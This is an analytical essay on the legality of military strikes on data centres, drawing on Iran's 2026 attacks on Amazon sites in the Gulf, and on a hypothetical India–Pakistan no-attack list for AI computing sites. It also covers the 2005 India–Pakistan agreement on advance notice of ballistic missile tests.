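On 21 July, after a ceasefire had broken down, the IRGC claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently verified this. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because the IRGC had already said in April that it had destroyed this infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since then. However, AWS has three sites in Bahrain, so the missiles could have hit a different one. The IRGC called the attack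 a response to American strikes on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant that Iran was building, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. If so, Iran attacked a data centre in retaliation for strikes on a nuclear site, and an agreement that protected only one of these kinds of site would leave the other open to retaliation.

Less is known about the strikes on Iran's own data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and SMEX adds that one reportedly had links to the IRGC. Moffet and Travers describe the bombing as a response to the attacks on Amazon, but this is uncertain because the United States and Israel had already been bombing Iran for several days.

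### Whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site

Iran almost certainly meant to hit the two UAE sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the drones were accurate enough to hit a building of that size.

Accounts of the Bahrain strike on 1 March differ. AWS mentioned only a drone strike nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the facility. UNIDIR also counts all three sites as targets. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or hit a different intended target.

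The physical evidence could fit either explanation, and Iran had an incentive to present a lucky near miss as deliberate. The IRGC's later claims suggest that it was willing to attack Amazon in Bahrain by April, but they do not show what it intended on 1 March. That intention would determine whether Iran had broken a promise under the "aimed at" wording of the 1988 agreement.

### Iran's stated reason and the evidence of military use

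The IRGC told state media that it attacked the centres to identify their role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", but bombing a building seems unlikely to reveal how it was used. RUSI suggests other motives, including damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, warning companies that supply the American military, and disrupting daily life. These are more convincing, and they would not require Iran to know who was using the centres.

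American forces use AWS, one of four companies on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Kahn reports that the military runs Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS for some intelligence work. But there is no public evidence that any military used the Gulf sites that Iran hit. According to Just Security, the United States probably did not store sensitive data there, because it generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on its own bases. Running AI software there is more plausible, since a nearby data centre responds faster than one on another continent.

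### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war is the set of international rules on what a state may attack in an armed conflict and how. It divides all objects into civilian objects and military objectives, and the first Additional Protocol of 1977 defines both categories. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined that treaty, but Just Security explains that the same basic rules bind them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

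A data centre is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If it fails either condition, it is a civilian object, and deliberately attacking it is illegal.

Whether a data centre contributes to military action usually depends on its present and intended future use. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the army. A centre that processes military intelligence clearly contributes, whereas one that holds only the personnel records of park rangers does not. This part of the test is fairly easy to meet, according to Just Security.

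The advantage requirement is harder to meet, because the advantage must be concrete, not hypothetical. An attacker could not justify bombing a data centre merely because an army had once trained an AI model there, if the model now ran elsewhere and the army had no further plans for the building. A data centre could therefore gain or lose protection as its work changed, without any change visible from outside.

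If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the site as civilian. Under the American military's own manual, commanders should presume that a site is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. Few attackers are completely certain, however, and how much doubt is acceptable depends on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause. The attacker must also make this judgement before the attack. Taken literally, Iran's stated reason therefore damages its case, because bombing a building to find out what it does implies that Iran did not know beforehand.

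The rule on doubt could protect most commercial data centres if states applied it strictly. RUSI points out that large cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each client's work. But a state at war may be tempted to treat an enemy's known reliance on a cloud company as evidence that every building the company owns is a military target.

### A bank and an army in one building

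Suppose a data centre runs a bank's payment system in one room and an army's targeting software in another. An attacker has reliable intelligence that the army is using the software in the current war. The software contributes to military action, and destroying it would hinder the army's strikes, so the building passes both parts of the test. On the prevailing view, the whole building, including the bank's room, is then a military objective.

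The attacker must still obey two other rules. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. States and lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to the bank's servers.

The United States and Israel treat a building as a single object if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. They would not count the loss of the bank's servers as civilian damage, but they would count injuries to civilians inside and damage to neighbouring buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count the civilian parts, and so would have to weigh the loss of the bank's servers against the military gain and consider whether a cyber-attack on the software or a strike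 on the army's room alone would work. If a missile strike on the whole building were the only feasible method, the ICRC's view would still allow it, provided the civilian harm was not excessive.

Neither view gives the bank's customers much protection. Losing access to an account counts as an inconvenience, which the attacker may ignore unless it foreseeably leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. If the room held hospital records instead, the attacker would have to consider foreseeable deaths from their loss under both views. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is not, the permanent loss of a customer's files in Bahrain would not count as damage in its own right.

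Moffet and Travers take the stricter position that an attack on a data centre used by both civilians and an army risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which objects to crippling a mostly civilian centre when a more precise cyber weapon would work. That argument is weaker when the attacker has no such weapon, and it is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that the whole building becomes a target.

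They conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also thought the attack on the UAE sites was probably unlawful. Just Security agrees that the strikes were illegal if the centres had no present or planned military use, but gives no final verdict because it does not know whether they had any. On the public evidence, the case against Iran is strong, since Iran has produced nothing to show that it knew of a military use.

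A state that hosts or uses a data centre must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which could mean keeping military work out of centres that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea built a separate data centre for its armed forces, and Just Security notes that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 left civilian services unaffected. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that state-owned centres could not. Because the law requires only "feasible" precautions, a government that finds separation costly or militarily inconvenient has wide discretion to avoid it.

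### How backup copies affect the military gain

Cloud companies keep copies of data and software in several places, which is called redundancy. If the army in the example has a second copy of its targeting software running elsewhere, losing the first may interrupt its work only briefly. The attacker would then gain less from the strike, so less harm to civilians would be justified.

Redundancy does not by itself make the first centre a civilian object, because the centre is still running the software and destroying it leaves the army with one copy fewer. Just Security regards destroying that copy as a definite but limited advantage, and takes the backups into account when it weighs proportionality. UNIDIR says that any assessment of definite advantage must disregard redundancy. A practical reason for this approach is that an army could otherwise make all its data centres immune by copying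 its software between them.

Backups can also reduce the civilian harm that an attacker has to weigh. A bank with a copy abroad may resume work within hours, but some governments require certain data to stay in the country. Customers also cannot rely on backups to survive a long campaign. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

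### What a promise between two rivals could settle

A data centre's legal protection depends on facts that an attacker usually cannot check and that may change from day to day. Two rivals could avoid this problem by promising in advance not to attack particular sites, whatever work they were doing, as in the 1988 agreement on nuclear installations. Their promise could also specify whether the civilian part of a mixed site counts, whether destroying data counts as damage, and how far each side must separate its military computing from civilian services.

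A promise between two states not to attack each other's data centres would not protect sites in other countries. If the United States and Iran had made an agreement like the 1988 one between India and Pakistan, it would not have covered Amazon's data centres in the UAE or Bahrain. UNIDIR warns that armies may depend on data centres in neutral states, giving their enemies a reason to attack sites far from the fighting.

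James Shires, of the think tank Virtual Routes, told Desmarais that agreements to protect data centres were "unlikely" if opponents were openly willing to attack critical infrastructure. His doubt is reasonable for Iran and the United States, which were at war. India and Pakistan made their agreement before either had bombed the other's nuclear sites, and rivals may likewise find it easier to agree on data centres before either has attacked one.

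## A no-attack list for AI computing sites

The officials who negotiated the 1988 agreement limited it to a promise not to attack, a definition of the sites covered, and an exchange of lists. According to Mehmood, both delegations thought that anything more would exceed what Rajiv Gandhi and Zia had authorised. A similar agreement on computing sites could use the same three elements, but data centres differ from reactors in ways that would affect each one.

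### A hypothetical pledge

The text below is hypothetical and does not come from either government. It follows the 1988 agreement as closely as the subject allows.

1. Neither state shall carry out, encourage or assist any action aimed at destroying, damaging or disabling a listed computing site in the other state, whether by physical or digital means.
2. A computing site is a data centre that uses at least 20 megawatts of electricity for specialised AI chips. It includes cooling equipment, transformers and generators that serve only that data centre.
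3. On 1 January each year, each state shall give the other a list of up to ten computing sites, with their coordinates.
4. A listed site keeps its protection whoever uses it, but neither state shall use a listed site to select targets or control weapons.
5. The pledge takes effect once both states have ratified it. Either state may withdraw with six months' notice.

### Chips, electricity or use

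The definition in clause 2 could be based on a site's function, its number of chips or its electricity use. Function is the least workable basis, because the same chips can be used to train a model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and a rival could not see the change from outside.

The number of chips is a better guide to what a site could do. Analysts often convert different chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. In June 2026 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, told shareholders that the first 120 megawatts of the company's site at Jamnagar could hold the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s, according to FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026). That is about 1,700 per megawatt. But Ambani based the conversion for the first batch of chips on how well they run finished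 models, and a comparison based on training might give a different number. India and Pakistan would have to agree on a new conversion for every generation of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also notes that an H100 is small enough to smuggle, so a declared total could soon be out of date.

Electricity is easier to check, since a rival can estimate it from the transformers, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images, but it is a crude measure of computing. At Ambani's ratio, 20 megawatts would support about 33,000 H100 equivalents, but the same power will support more computing as chips improve. Ordinary servers and bitcoin-mining machines can also use as much electricity as AI chips, and a satellite image may not show which a building contains.

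### Protection by definition or by list

The 1988 agreement seems to protect any nuclear site that meets its definition, even one that is missing from the lists. That rule is tolerable for reactors, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but many data centres look like warehouses. If the definition alone protected data centres, Pakistan could bomb one without knowing what it was and break the pledge unknowingly. India could also keep a military data centre secret and claim protection for it only after an attack.

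Clause 1 therefore protects only listed sites, and the definition determines which sites a state may list. A commander can tell from the list whether a site is protected. This also avoids a dispute like the one over whether an incomplete nuclear list breaches the 1988 agreement, because clause 3 lets each state choose which sites to leave out.

The disadvantage is that a state might list a military headquarters that had enough chips to qualify. The limit of ten sites discourages this, since each doubtful entry would take a place from a valuable civilian site. Giving both countries the same limit would also offset India's larger number of sites, as Dalton's equal lists of dams would have done, but only if Pakistan had enough computing sites to fill its list.

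### Military users

The 1988 agreement protects a nuclear plant even if it makes material for weapons. Clause 4 likewise protects a computing site even if an army uses it. The law of war already protects civilian sites, so a promise that ended once an army began using the site would add little.

Armed forces would find a no-attack list harder to accept for data centres than for nuclear plants. A uranium plant adds to an arsenal over months or years, so an enemy loses little by leaving it alone during a short war. Targeting software running in a data centre can help direct a strike within hours, so a commander whose troops were under fire would have an obvious reason to attack the building.

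The second half of clause 4 is meant to reduce that pressure by keeping such software out of listed sites. Neither state could verify that the other had complied. Ambani said that Reliance's AI platforms would serve governments as well as consumers and companies, and a government customer could be a defence ministry. If Pakistan suspected India of breaking the rule, it should be able to protest or withdraw from the pledge, but not to attack a site that was still on the list. Otherwise suspicion alone could end the protection. The six-month notice period in clause 5 serves the same purpose, though a government that felt seriously threatened might not wait.

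### Digital attacks and power supplies

The 1988 agreement may not cover a cyber-attack that stops a site working without damaging it. Such attacks are a larger part of the danger for data centres than for reactors, so clause 1 adds "disabling" and mentions digital means. It might also need to mention deleting data, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object that an attack can damage.

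The clause does not forbid spying. Brookings lists the theft of model weights, the numerical values a model learns during training, as a risk to advanced data centres. Neither country's intelligence service would be likely to give up the chance to steal them. As with Mehmood's proposed ban for nuclear sites, the victim could not be sure that an intruder had come only to spy.

Power and cooling equipment needs protection too. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large group of chips offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, so a pledge that covered only the rooms containing the chips would be easy to evade. Extending the pledge to the whole electricity grid would be too broad, because the same lines supply air bases and arms factories, which neither state would agree to spare. As a compromise, Clause 2 covers only equipment that serves the data centre alone.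 This leaves shared substations open to attack, which a determined attacker could exploit.

### Jamnagar as an entry on the list

Reliance runs the world's largest single-site refining complex at Jamnagar, near the coast of Gujarat in western India. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company and its telecoms arm, Jio, would invest $109.8 billion in AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and that Jio was building data centres at Jamnagar with a planned capacity of several gigawatts. Total Telecom puts the eventual target at 3 gigawatts.

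Most of this is still a long way off. Ambani said in June that the first 120 megawatts would enter service by the end of 2026. That month Reliance also announced a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar, which it expects to deliver within two years and may later expand, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). The American company Meta will lease capacity there, partly for AI, according to Business Standard's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*. If the two projects are separate, they total 288 megawatts, less than a tenth of the eventual target.

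Both would easily exceed the 20-megawatt threshold if most of their electricity went to AI chips. An entry on India's list might give the name "Reliance data centre, Jamnagar" and a latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, as the 1999 nuclear lists did. Rounding could put the listed point about a kilometre from the actual site.

Pakistan would learn almost nothing about the site's location from the entry. Reliance has publicised the project, and commercial satellites can photograph construction on this scale. Mehmood says that Pakistan lacks reliable satellite coverage of India, but it would need only a few purchased images to find a data centre beside a famous refinery. The entry would reveal more about India's priorities, because it would show that India considered the site worth one of its ten places. If India left the site off, Pakistan could suspect that it had done so in order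 to run targeting software there.

Vague coordinates would cause more trouble than they prevented. Mehmood calculates that a nuclear site may lie anywhere within 6 kilometres of its listed point. If the data centre and the refinery are close together, a circle of that size around the data centre could include the refinery. Pakistan would then have to spare a refinery that the pledge did not mention, or decide for itself where the protected area ended. The same dispute would arise at Jamnagar under one reading of the 1988 text that Mehmood describes, in which an "installation" is a wide area that may contain several facilities.

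Rough coordinates make sense for a nuclear site whose exact position is secret, but they have no such benefit for a data centre that its owner has advertised, so the two governments should exchange its exact boundary. They could still use rough coordinates for any site whose position was not public.

Even with an exact boundary, Pakistan would not break Clause 1 if it attacked the refinery and a stray missile or spreading fire destroyed the data centre, because the clause copies the words "aimed at" from the 1988 agreement. Clause 2 would not cover a water plant that served both the data centre and the refinery. The Meta data centre will use desalinated seawater for cooling, and Reliance will manage its water, power and network connections. Ambani said that Reliance's own AI site would run entirely on the company's solar power from Kutch, a district that borders Pakistan. Solar farms and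 power lines there would be closer to Pakistan than Jamnagar is, and would be unprotected unless they served only the data centre.

### India's offers of 1994 and 1998

A pledge on computing sites would commit Pakistan to sparing some of India's most valuable economic assets. India has twice asked for a much broader pledge. In January 1994, it sent Pakistan six "non-papers", or informal diplomatic proposals, which included extending the 1988 agreement to population centres and economic targets.

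According to Mehmood, Pakistan studied the offer seriously but had a diplomatic objection. Neither country then admitted to having nuclear weapons, and Pakistan wanted both to renounce them. In 1991 it had proposed a conference with India, China, Russia and the United States to arrange this, but India had refused. Pakistani officials thought a promise to spare cities could make nuclear weapons in South Asia seem lawful. They also expected a sharp reaction from foreign governments trying to stop the spread of such weapons.

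They also objected that a promise on paper would leave Indian troops and aircraft within reach of Pakistan's cities. Pakistan therefore countered by asking for "practical manifestations of good intentions" to accompany the pledge. These included removing troop concentrations opposite major population centres and withdrawing missiles, long-range artillery and aircraft able to strike deep inside the other country. India did not respond favourably. Most of its forces have historically faced Pakistan, so it would have had to redeploy much of its army in return for a promise.

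India repeated its offer in October 1998, five months after both countries tested nuclear weapons. The tests had largely removed the diplomatic objection, since neither country's weapons were still secret, but Pakistan refused again, which suggests that the military objection mattered more. Mehmood writes that Pakistan's negotiators recognised the humanitarian value of the idea but would not accept it without some protection against India's conventional forces. His source is a 2017 interview with Akram Zaki, a senior Pakistani official whose posts Mehmood dates to 1991–1993. Zaki may not have taken part in the 1998 talks, but his explanation matches Pakistan's position four years earlier.

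### Why Pakistan may want economic targets exposed

Mehmood puts Pakistan's economy at about a tenth of the size of India's and its defence budget at about an eleventh. Many of Pakistan's main cities, industries and transport routes lie close to the Indian border, so its army has little room to retreat. Pakistan might lose a war with India, so it tries to prevent one by threatening India with losses that would outweigh any victory. Military planners call cities and industries "countervalue" targets, because an attack on them destroys what a country values rather than the forces that defend it.

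If Pakistan promised to spare those targets, Indian leaders might conclude that they could fight a conventional war with acceptable losses. India would risk less by making the same promise, because it could still rely on its larger army and air force. The pledge would therefore weaken Pakistan more than India. This imbalance would grow with the value of the protected sites, and a large AI data centre is very valuable.

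A threat that Indian media attributed to Field Marshal Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, fits this reasoning. On 8 August 2025, at the dinner in Tampa where he reportedly spoke of destroying Indian dams, Munir reportedly also named the Jamnagar refinery as a possible target. He referred to a social media post from the fighting that May, which had combined a photograph of Ambani with a verse from the Quran. He reportedly said that he had approved the post himself, as a warning of how Pakistan would act in another conflict, according to Business Today's *Pakistan army chief Asim Munir singles out Mukesh Ambani's Jamnagar refinery* (2025). The United Service Institution of India's *The Asim Munir Conundrum and Indian Options*, an article by a retired Indian brigadier, identifies the verse as part of al-Fil, a chapter in which birds drop stones on an invading army.

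Like the remark about dams, these words are unconfirmed and come from guests' accounts of a closed dinner. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pakistan's Army Chief Sparks Alarm with Nuclear Threats on U.S. Soil* attributes the refinery remark to Indian media. It adds that another reported remark, about taking "half the world" down with Pakistan, did not appear in the excerpts Pakistani officials shared. Pakistan's foreign office responded by calling the country a responsible nuclear state with full civilian control over its weapons.

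The retired brigadier interprets the threat as a shift from military to economic targets. That may overstate the change, because Pakistan had already refused to rule out economic targets in 1994 and 1998. Naming a particular refinery would still have been new. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan's army sees Jamnagar as a useful target partly because India would hate to lose it. Adding several gigawatts of computing there would make it even more useful, and Pakistan less willing to promise not to attack it.

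### What could make restraint mutual

A strike on a reactor can spread radiation over a wide area. The wind might carry some of it back to the attacker, and retaliation could leave both sides contaminated. Mehmood describes an argument that India decided against attacking Pakistan's nuclear sites in the 1980s partly for fear that its own strike would contaminate the area around Islamabad and Pakistan's reply would contaminate the area around Bombay. A burning data centre has no comparable effect, so an attacker would need some other reason to hold back.

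Harm to civilians is one possible reason not to attack AI computing sites. Jio has more than 524 million mobile users, and Reliance plans AI services for healthcare, education, farming and small shops. A government that cares about its reputation might hesitate to disrupt these services. But the ability to harm India is central to Pakistan's deterrence, and disruption on that scale would harm India. Concern for civilians would restrain both sides more reliably if Indians and Pakistanis depended on the same data centres, which is unlikely while relations remain as they are.

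Foreign companies might provide a better reason. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. These estimates are rough, because the data end in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, but they suggest that an attack on a large data centre would often damage an American business.

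Reliance would operate the building that Meta uses at Jamnagar, but Meta would lose computing capacity if Pakistan destroyed it. Pakistan would also risk its trade and diplomatic gains with the United States by bombing an American company's computers. Munir had lunch with President Trump at the White House two months before the Tampa dinner, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs describes trade deals and warming relations between the two countries.

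Foreign ownership can also make an attack more likely. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf during its war with the United States and later threatened other American technology companies. A foreign owner therefore protects a site only from a rival that wants good relations with the owner's country. The rival could stop wanting them during the decades a data centre may be in use.

Fear of losing similar sites in return would be a more dependable restraint, but India has much more to lose. Business Today's *Adani joins hands with US firm Jabil to manufacture AI hardware* cites a projection that India's data-centre capacity will reach 5 to 8 gigawatts by 2030. The Adani Group plans 5 gigawatts of AI-ready data centres by 2035. Financial Express' *ReNew to invest Rs 80,000 crore in Andhra* (2026) reports a plan for another gigawatt at Anakapalli, on India's east coast. With the 3 gigawatts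 intended for Jamnagar, these plans total 9 gigawatts, more than the national projection for 2030, so some will probably arrive later or not at all.

Pakistan's ambitions are smaller. Its finance ministry announced in May 2025 that the government would allocate 2,000 megawatts of electricity to bitcoin mining and AI data centres. This plan does not show how many AI chips Pakistan has, and only part of the power could support AI computing sites, because machines built for bitcoin mining cannot train AI models. If Pakistan had no site above the 20-megawatt threshold, it would have nothing to list and would gain nothing from India's promise.

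The two governments could address this imbalance by letting each other list different kinds of site. India might use its ten places for data centres, while Pakistan might choose a port or a power station. Pakistan would then receive something concrete for sparing part of India's economy, as it demanded in 1994, though its forces would still face a stronger army. The limit of ten would also weaken Pakistan's deterrence less than India's earlier offers would have, because most Indian industry would remain exposed. Mehmood thinks other countries should treat the 1988 agreement as a reference point and adapt it to their own circumstances, and a mixed list would apply that advice to India and Pakistan.

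### The conflict with deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think data centres should remain vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. They could respond by sabotaging the project, with methods ranging from covert cyber-attacks to physical strikes on data centres. If every government expected this response, none would have much to gain by racing ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

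A no-attack list would weaken the threat of sabotage. If the United States and China promised not to disable each other's computing sites, neither could sabotage a project it considered dangerous without breaking that promise. They could add an exception for dangerous training runs, but each would then decide for itself which of the other's projects were dangerous, so the most important data centres would have very little protection.

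The conflict is less serious for India and Pakistan at present. Brookings says large AI data centres often need gigawatts of electricity, while the first phase at Jamnagar will have 120 megawatts. Most of the services Ambani described involve running AI models for customers. Pakistan has more reason to value Jamnagar as an economic target than to fear what Reliance might train there. A 3-gigawatt campus could raise that fear later, but the hypothetical pledge would still protect the site because clause 2 sets a minimum size and no maximum.

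An upper limit on size could reconcile the two ideas. The list would protect moderate-sized data centres, which mostly serve customers, and leave the largest training sites open to sabotage. But a site's size does not reliably indicate its use, and a company could split a training run across several sites below the limit. India would also be reluctant to leave its most expensive data centres off the list.

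In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend more transparency about data centres and want governments to build them away from large populations. A list could provide some of that transparency, and it might help a saboteur avoid the wrong building. But the promise not to attack the listed sites conflicts with their strategy.

### Lists for monitoring

Another group of proposals would require governments to declare their data centres for monitoring. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, set out a detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs. Governments would track specialised chips and keep large groups of them at declared sites,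 where monitors could check how their owners used them.

A monitoring list needs to be complete, because a state could defeat the limits by hiding one large data centre. Besides each site's location, monitors would need to know how many chips it held and have some way of checking the work those chips did. In the 1988 negotiations, India resisted even a clause on regular contacts, for fear that it would lead to nuclear inspections. The hypothetical pledge avoids that objection by requiring only coordinates and allowing each state to leave sites out.

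Data-centre operators could do some of the monitoring. Richardson and colleagues discuss earlier proposals for operators to keep records, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce regulations. This could let the American government supervise data centres that American companies run abroad. It would be less useful between India and Pakistan, because Pakistan would have little reason to trust records kept by Reliance, an Indian company.

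A complete list would also be more useful to an attacker than the nuclear lists, whose omissions and vague coordinates help protect them from misuse. Governments that joined a monitoring agreement would therefore have good reason to ask for a promise of non-attack. If the promise covered only declared sites, it would reward governments for declaring them and leave secret data centres open to sabotage. This would preserve part of the threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on, though a rival would first have to find the secret site.

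## Advance notice of missile tests and military exercises

A no-attack list suits fixed sites such as reactors and data centres, but a missile test or naval exercise is over in minutes or days, and the other side could misread it while it is happening. India and Pakistan have three agreements meant to prevent such misreadings. Two date from 6 April 1991 and cover military exercises and flights near the border. The third, signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005, covers tests of ballistic missiles, which climb under rocket power and then fall towards their target.

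### What the 2005 agreement requires

The 2005 agreement fulfilled a promise the two governments made in 1999. Officials settled the text in New Delhi in August 2005, and a minister told India's Parliament that it aimed at "predictability and transparency of intent".

The signed text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, applies to any surface-to-surface ballistic missile launched from land or sea. It sets no minimum range and does not mention warheads, so it covers short-range missiles with conventional warheads. It does not cover cruise missiles, air-launched missiles or air-defence missiles. India tested two air-defence missiles on the day of the signing, as Dawn reported, without breaking the agreement.

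The testing state must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day window in which it intends to launch. The notice passes between the foreign ministries and high commissions, and both sides must keep it confidential. Its standard form has blanks only for the names of the two governments and the dates of the window. The form includes a declaration that the test will respect the agreement's distance rules, but does not identify the missile, launch site or target area.

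Under those rules, the launch site and planned flight path must be at least 40 kilometres from the international boundary and the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres from them. The signed text gives the 75-kilometre figure, but some accounts give 70, which appears in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), an unsigned copy with blanks for the place and date.

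The agreement took effect on signature for an initial term of five years. According to the Stimson Center copy, it then renews automatically for five years at a time unless either side decides otherwise, and a party can leave on six months' written notice. On that schedule, the latest extension began in October 2025, five months after the two countries had fought, without the governments having to meet or announce anything. It runs to October 2030.

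Article 8 also requires consultations at least once a year to review the agreement and consider amendments. But in May 2024 the Stimson Center found that the two countries had held no nuclear dialogue for a decade and had no working mechanism for reviewing any of their nuclear measures.

### How notice prevents a false alarm

Advance notice helps Pakistani officers interpret a launch in the few minutes they have. If radar detects a missile rising from Indian territory in a week for which India has announced a test, that test is by far the most likely explanation.

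Notice alone would not be enough, because a state could announce a test as cover for an attack. The distance rules reduce this danger because a missile heading for the border violates them even on an announced day, so the notice gives the other state no reason to ignore it. The rules also leave some room for error, since a missile that lands 50 kilometres short of its target or beyond it should still fall on the tester's side.

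The tester has to warn pilots and ships to keep clear anyway, and Article 3 requires those public warnings in addition to the confidential notice. The public warnings can put the tester at a disadvantage because they also help foreign governments watch the test. Airforce Technology's *India, Pakistan advance a diverse range of missiles* (2026) cites a Chatham House commentary that mentioned three delays to India's December 2025 test of its K-4 submarine-launched missile, reportedly because of Chinese research vessels in the Indian Ocean. The notice to Pakistan contains only dates, so it adds almost nothing to that disadvantage.

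### The Agni-4 test of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, India launched an Agni-4 ballistic missile from its test range in the eastern state of Odisha, according to Xinhua's *India test-fires medium-range ballistic missile* (2026). The notice for this test is confidential, but under the agreement India had to send it by 3 August if the launch fell on the first day of the window. If the launch fell on the fifth and last day, the window opened on 2 August and the deadline was 30 July.

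India would have filled in the opening and closing dates on the form and sent it to Pakistan through diplomatic channels. It would also have issued public warnings that closed areas of air and sea to traffic. Pakistan could combine the two, since the form identified the event as a ballistic missile test and the warnings showed roughly where it would take place.

If Pakistan detected the launch, its officers could check whether the date fell within the window and the missile was flying through the closed area. They could also see that it posed no threat to the border, because Odisha is on India's east coast, more than 1,000 kilometres from Pakistan. If bad weather had delayed the launch beyond the fifth day, India would have needed to send a new notice. The agreement requires no message after a launch, but India's defence ministry publicly named the missile and called the test a success.

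### Late and missing notices

Pakistan complained of short notice before India's Agni-5 test in March 2024. The Stimson Center memo describes a more serious lapse, in which India gave no notice of a submarine-launched ballistic missile test, even though the agreement plainly covers missiles launched from the sea. The memo also reports conflicting views about short-range ballistic missiles, and it says that the regular exchange of notices does not cover tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield). The agreement makes no exception for tactical nuclear weapons.

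Less is known about individual tests since the 2025 crisis. Pakistan launched two missiles in the days before the fighting, according to TRT World's *Pakistan flexes military muscle with 2nd missile test amid India standoff*, and both countries have tested several types since. The table shows which of these launches required notice under the agreement, but not whether the testing government gave it.

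| Launch | Missile | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2025 | Pakistani surface-to-surface missile, range 450 km | Yes, if ballistic |
| 5 May 2025 | Pakistani missile, range 120 km | Yes, if surface-to-surface and ballistic |
| December 2025 | Indian K-4, submarine-launched ballistic missile | Yes |
| December 2025 | Indian Pralay, "quasi-ballistic" missile | Probably |
| Winter 2025–26 | Pakistani Taimoor, air-launched cruise missile | No |
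| Early May 2026 | Indian Agni with multiple warheads | Yes |
| 14 May 2026 | Pakistani Fatah-4, cruise missile | No |
| 6 August 2026 | Indian Agni-4 | Yes |

The agreement does not define "ballistic", so it is unclear whether it covers the Pralay. The notices are confidential, so the best public evidence that the practice has continued is Jaishankar's general statement to parliament, made the day after the Agni-4 test. A notice for a particular test could still have been late or missing.

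### Why cruise missiles remain outside

A cruise missile flies under power like a small aircraft, often close to the ground. The Fatah-4 has a range of 750 kilometres and travels at about seven-tenths of the speed of sound, according to Indian Defense News' *India’s Missile Advances Counter Pakistan’s Fatah‑4 Precision Strike Test* (2026). A neighbour might detect such a missile late and struggle to tell where it was going.

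Analysts have often proposed extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles, especially after India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in 2022. The Stimson Center gives the main reasons this has not happened. The accident did not turn into a crisis, so neither government felt much need for a new rule. India's government, which has kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019, also did not want to appear to accept Pakistani criticism. In addition, India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, while Pakistan has developed nuclear-capable ones. The 2005 agreement reflected a shared view that ballistic missiles were mainly for nuclear warheads, so India fears that giving the same notice of BrahMos cruise missile tests would suggest that the BrahMos might also carry nuclear warheads.

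This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the 2005 text also applies to conventional ballistic missiles, so giving notice of a test does not indicate the type of warhead. India could also ask for a clause saying so. The lack of political interest is harder to overcome, and the annual consultations at which the two sides could have discussed an amendment have lapsed.

Governments also have less incentive to announce cruise missile tests. Unlike a ballistic missile, a low-flying cruise missile might escape the neighbour's notice, and announcing the test would give up that secrecy.

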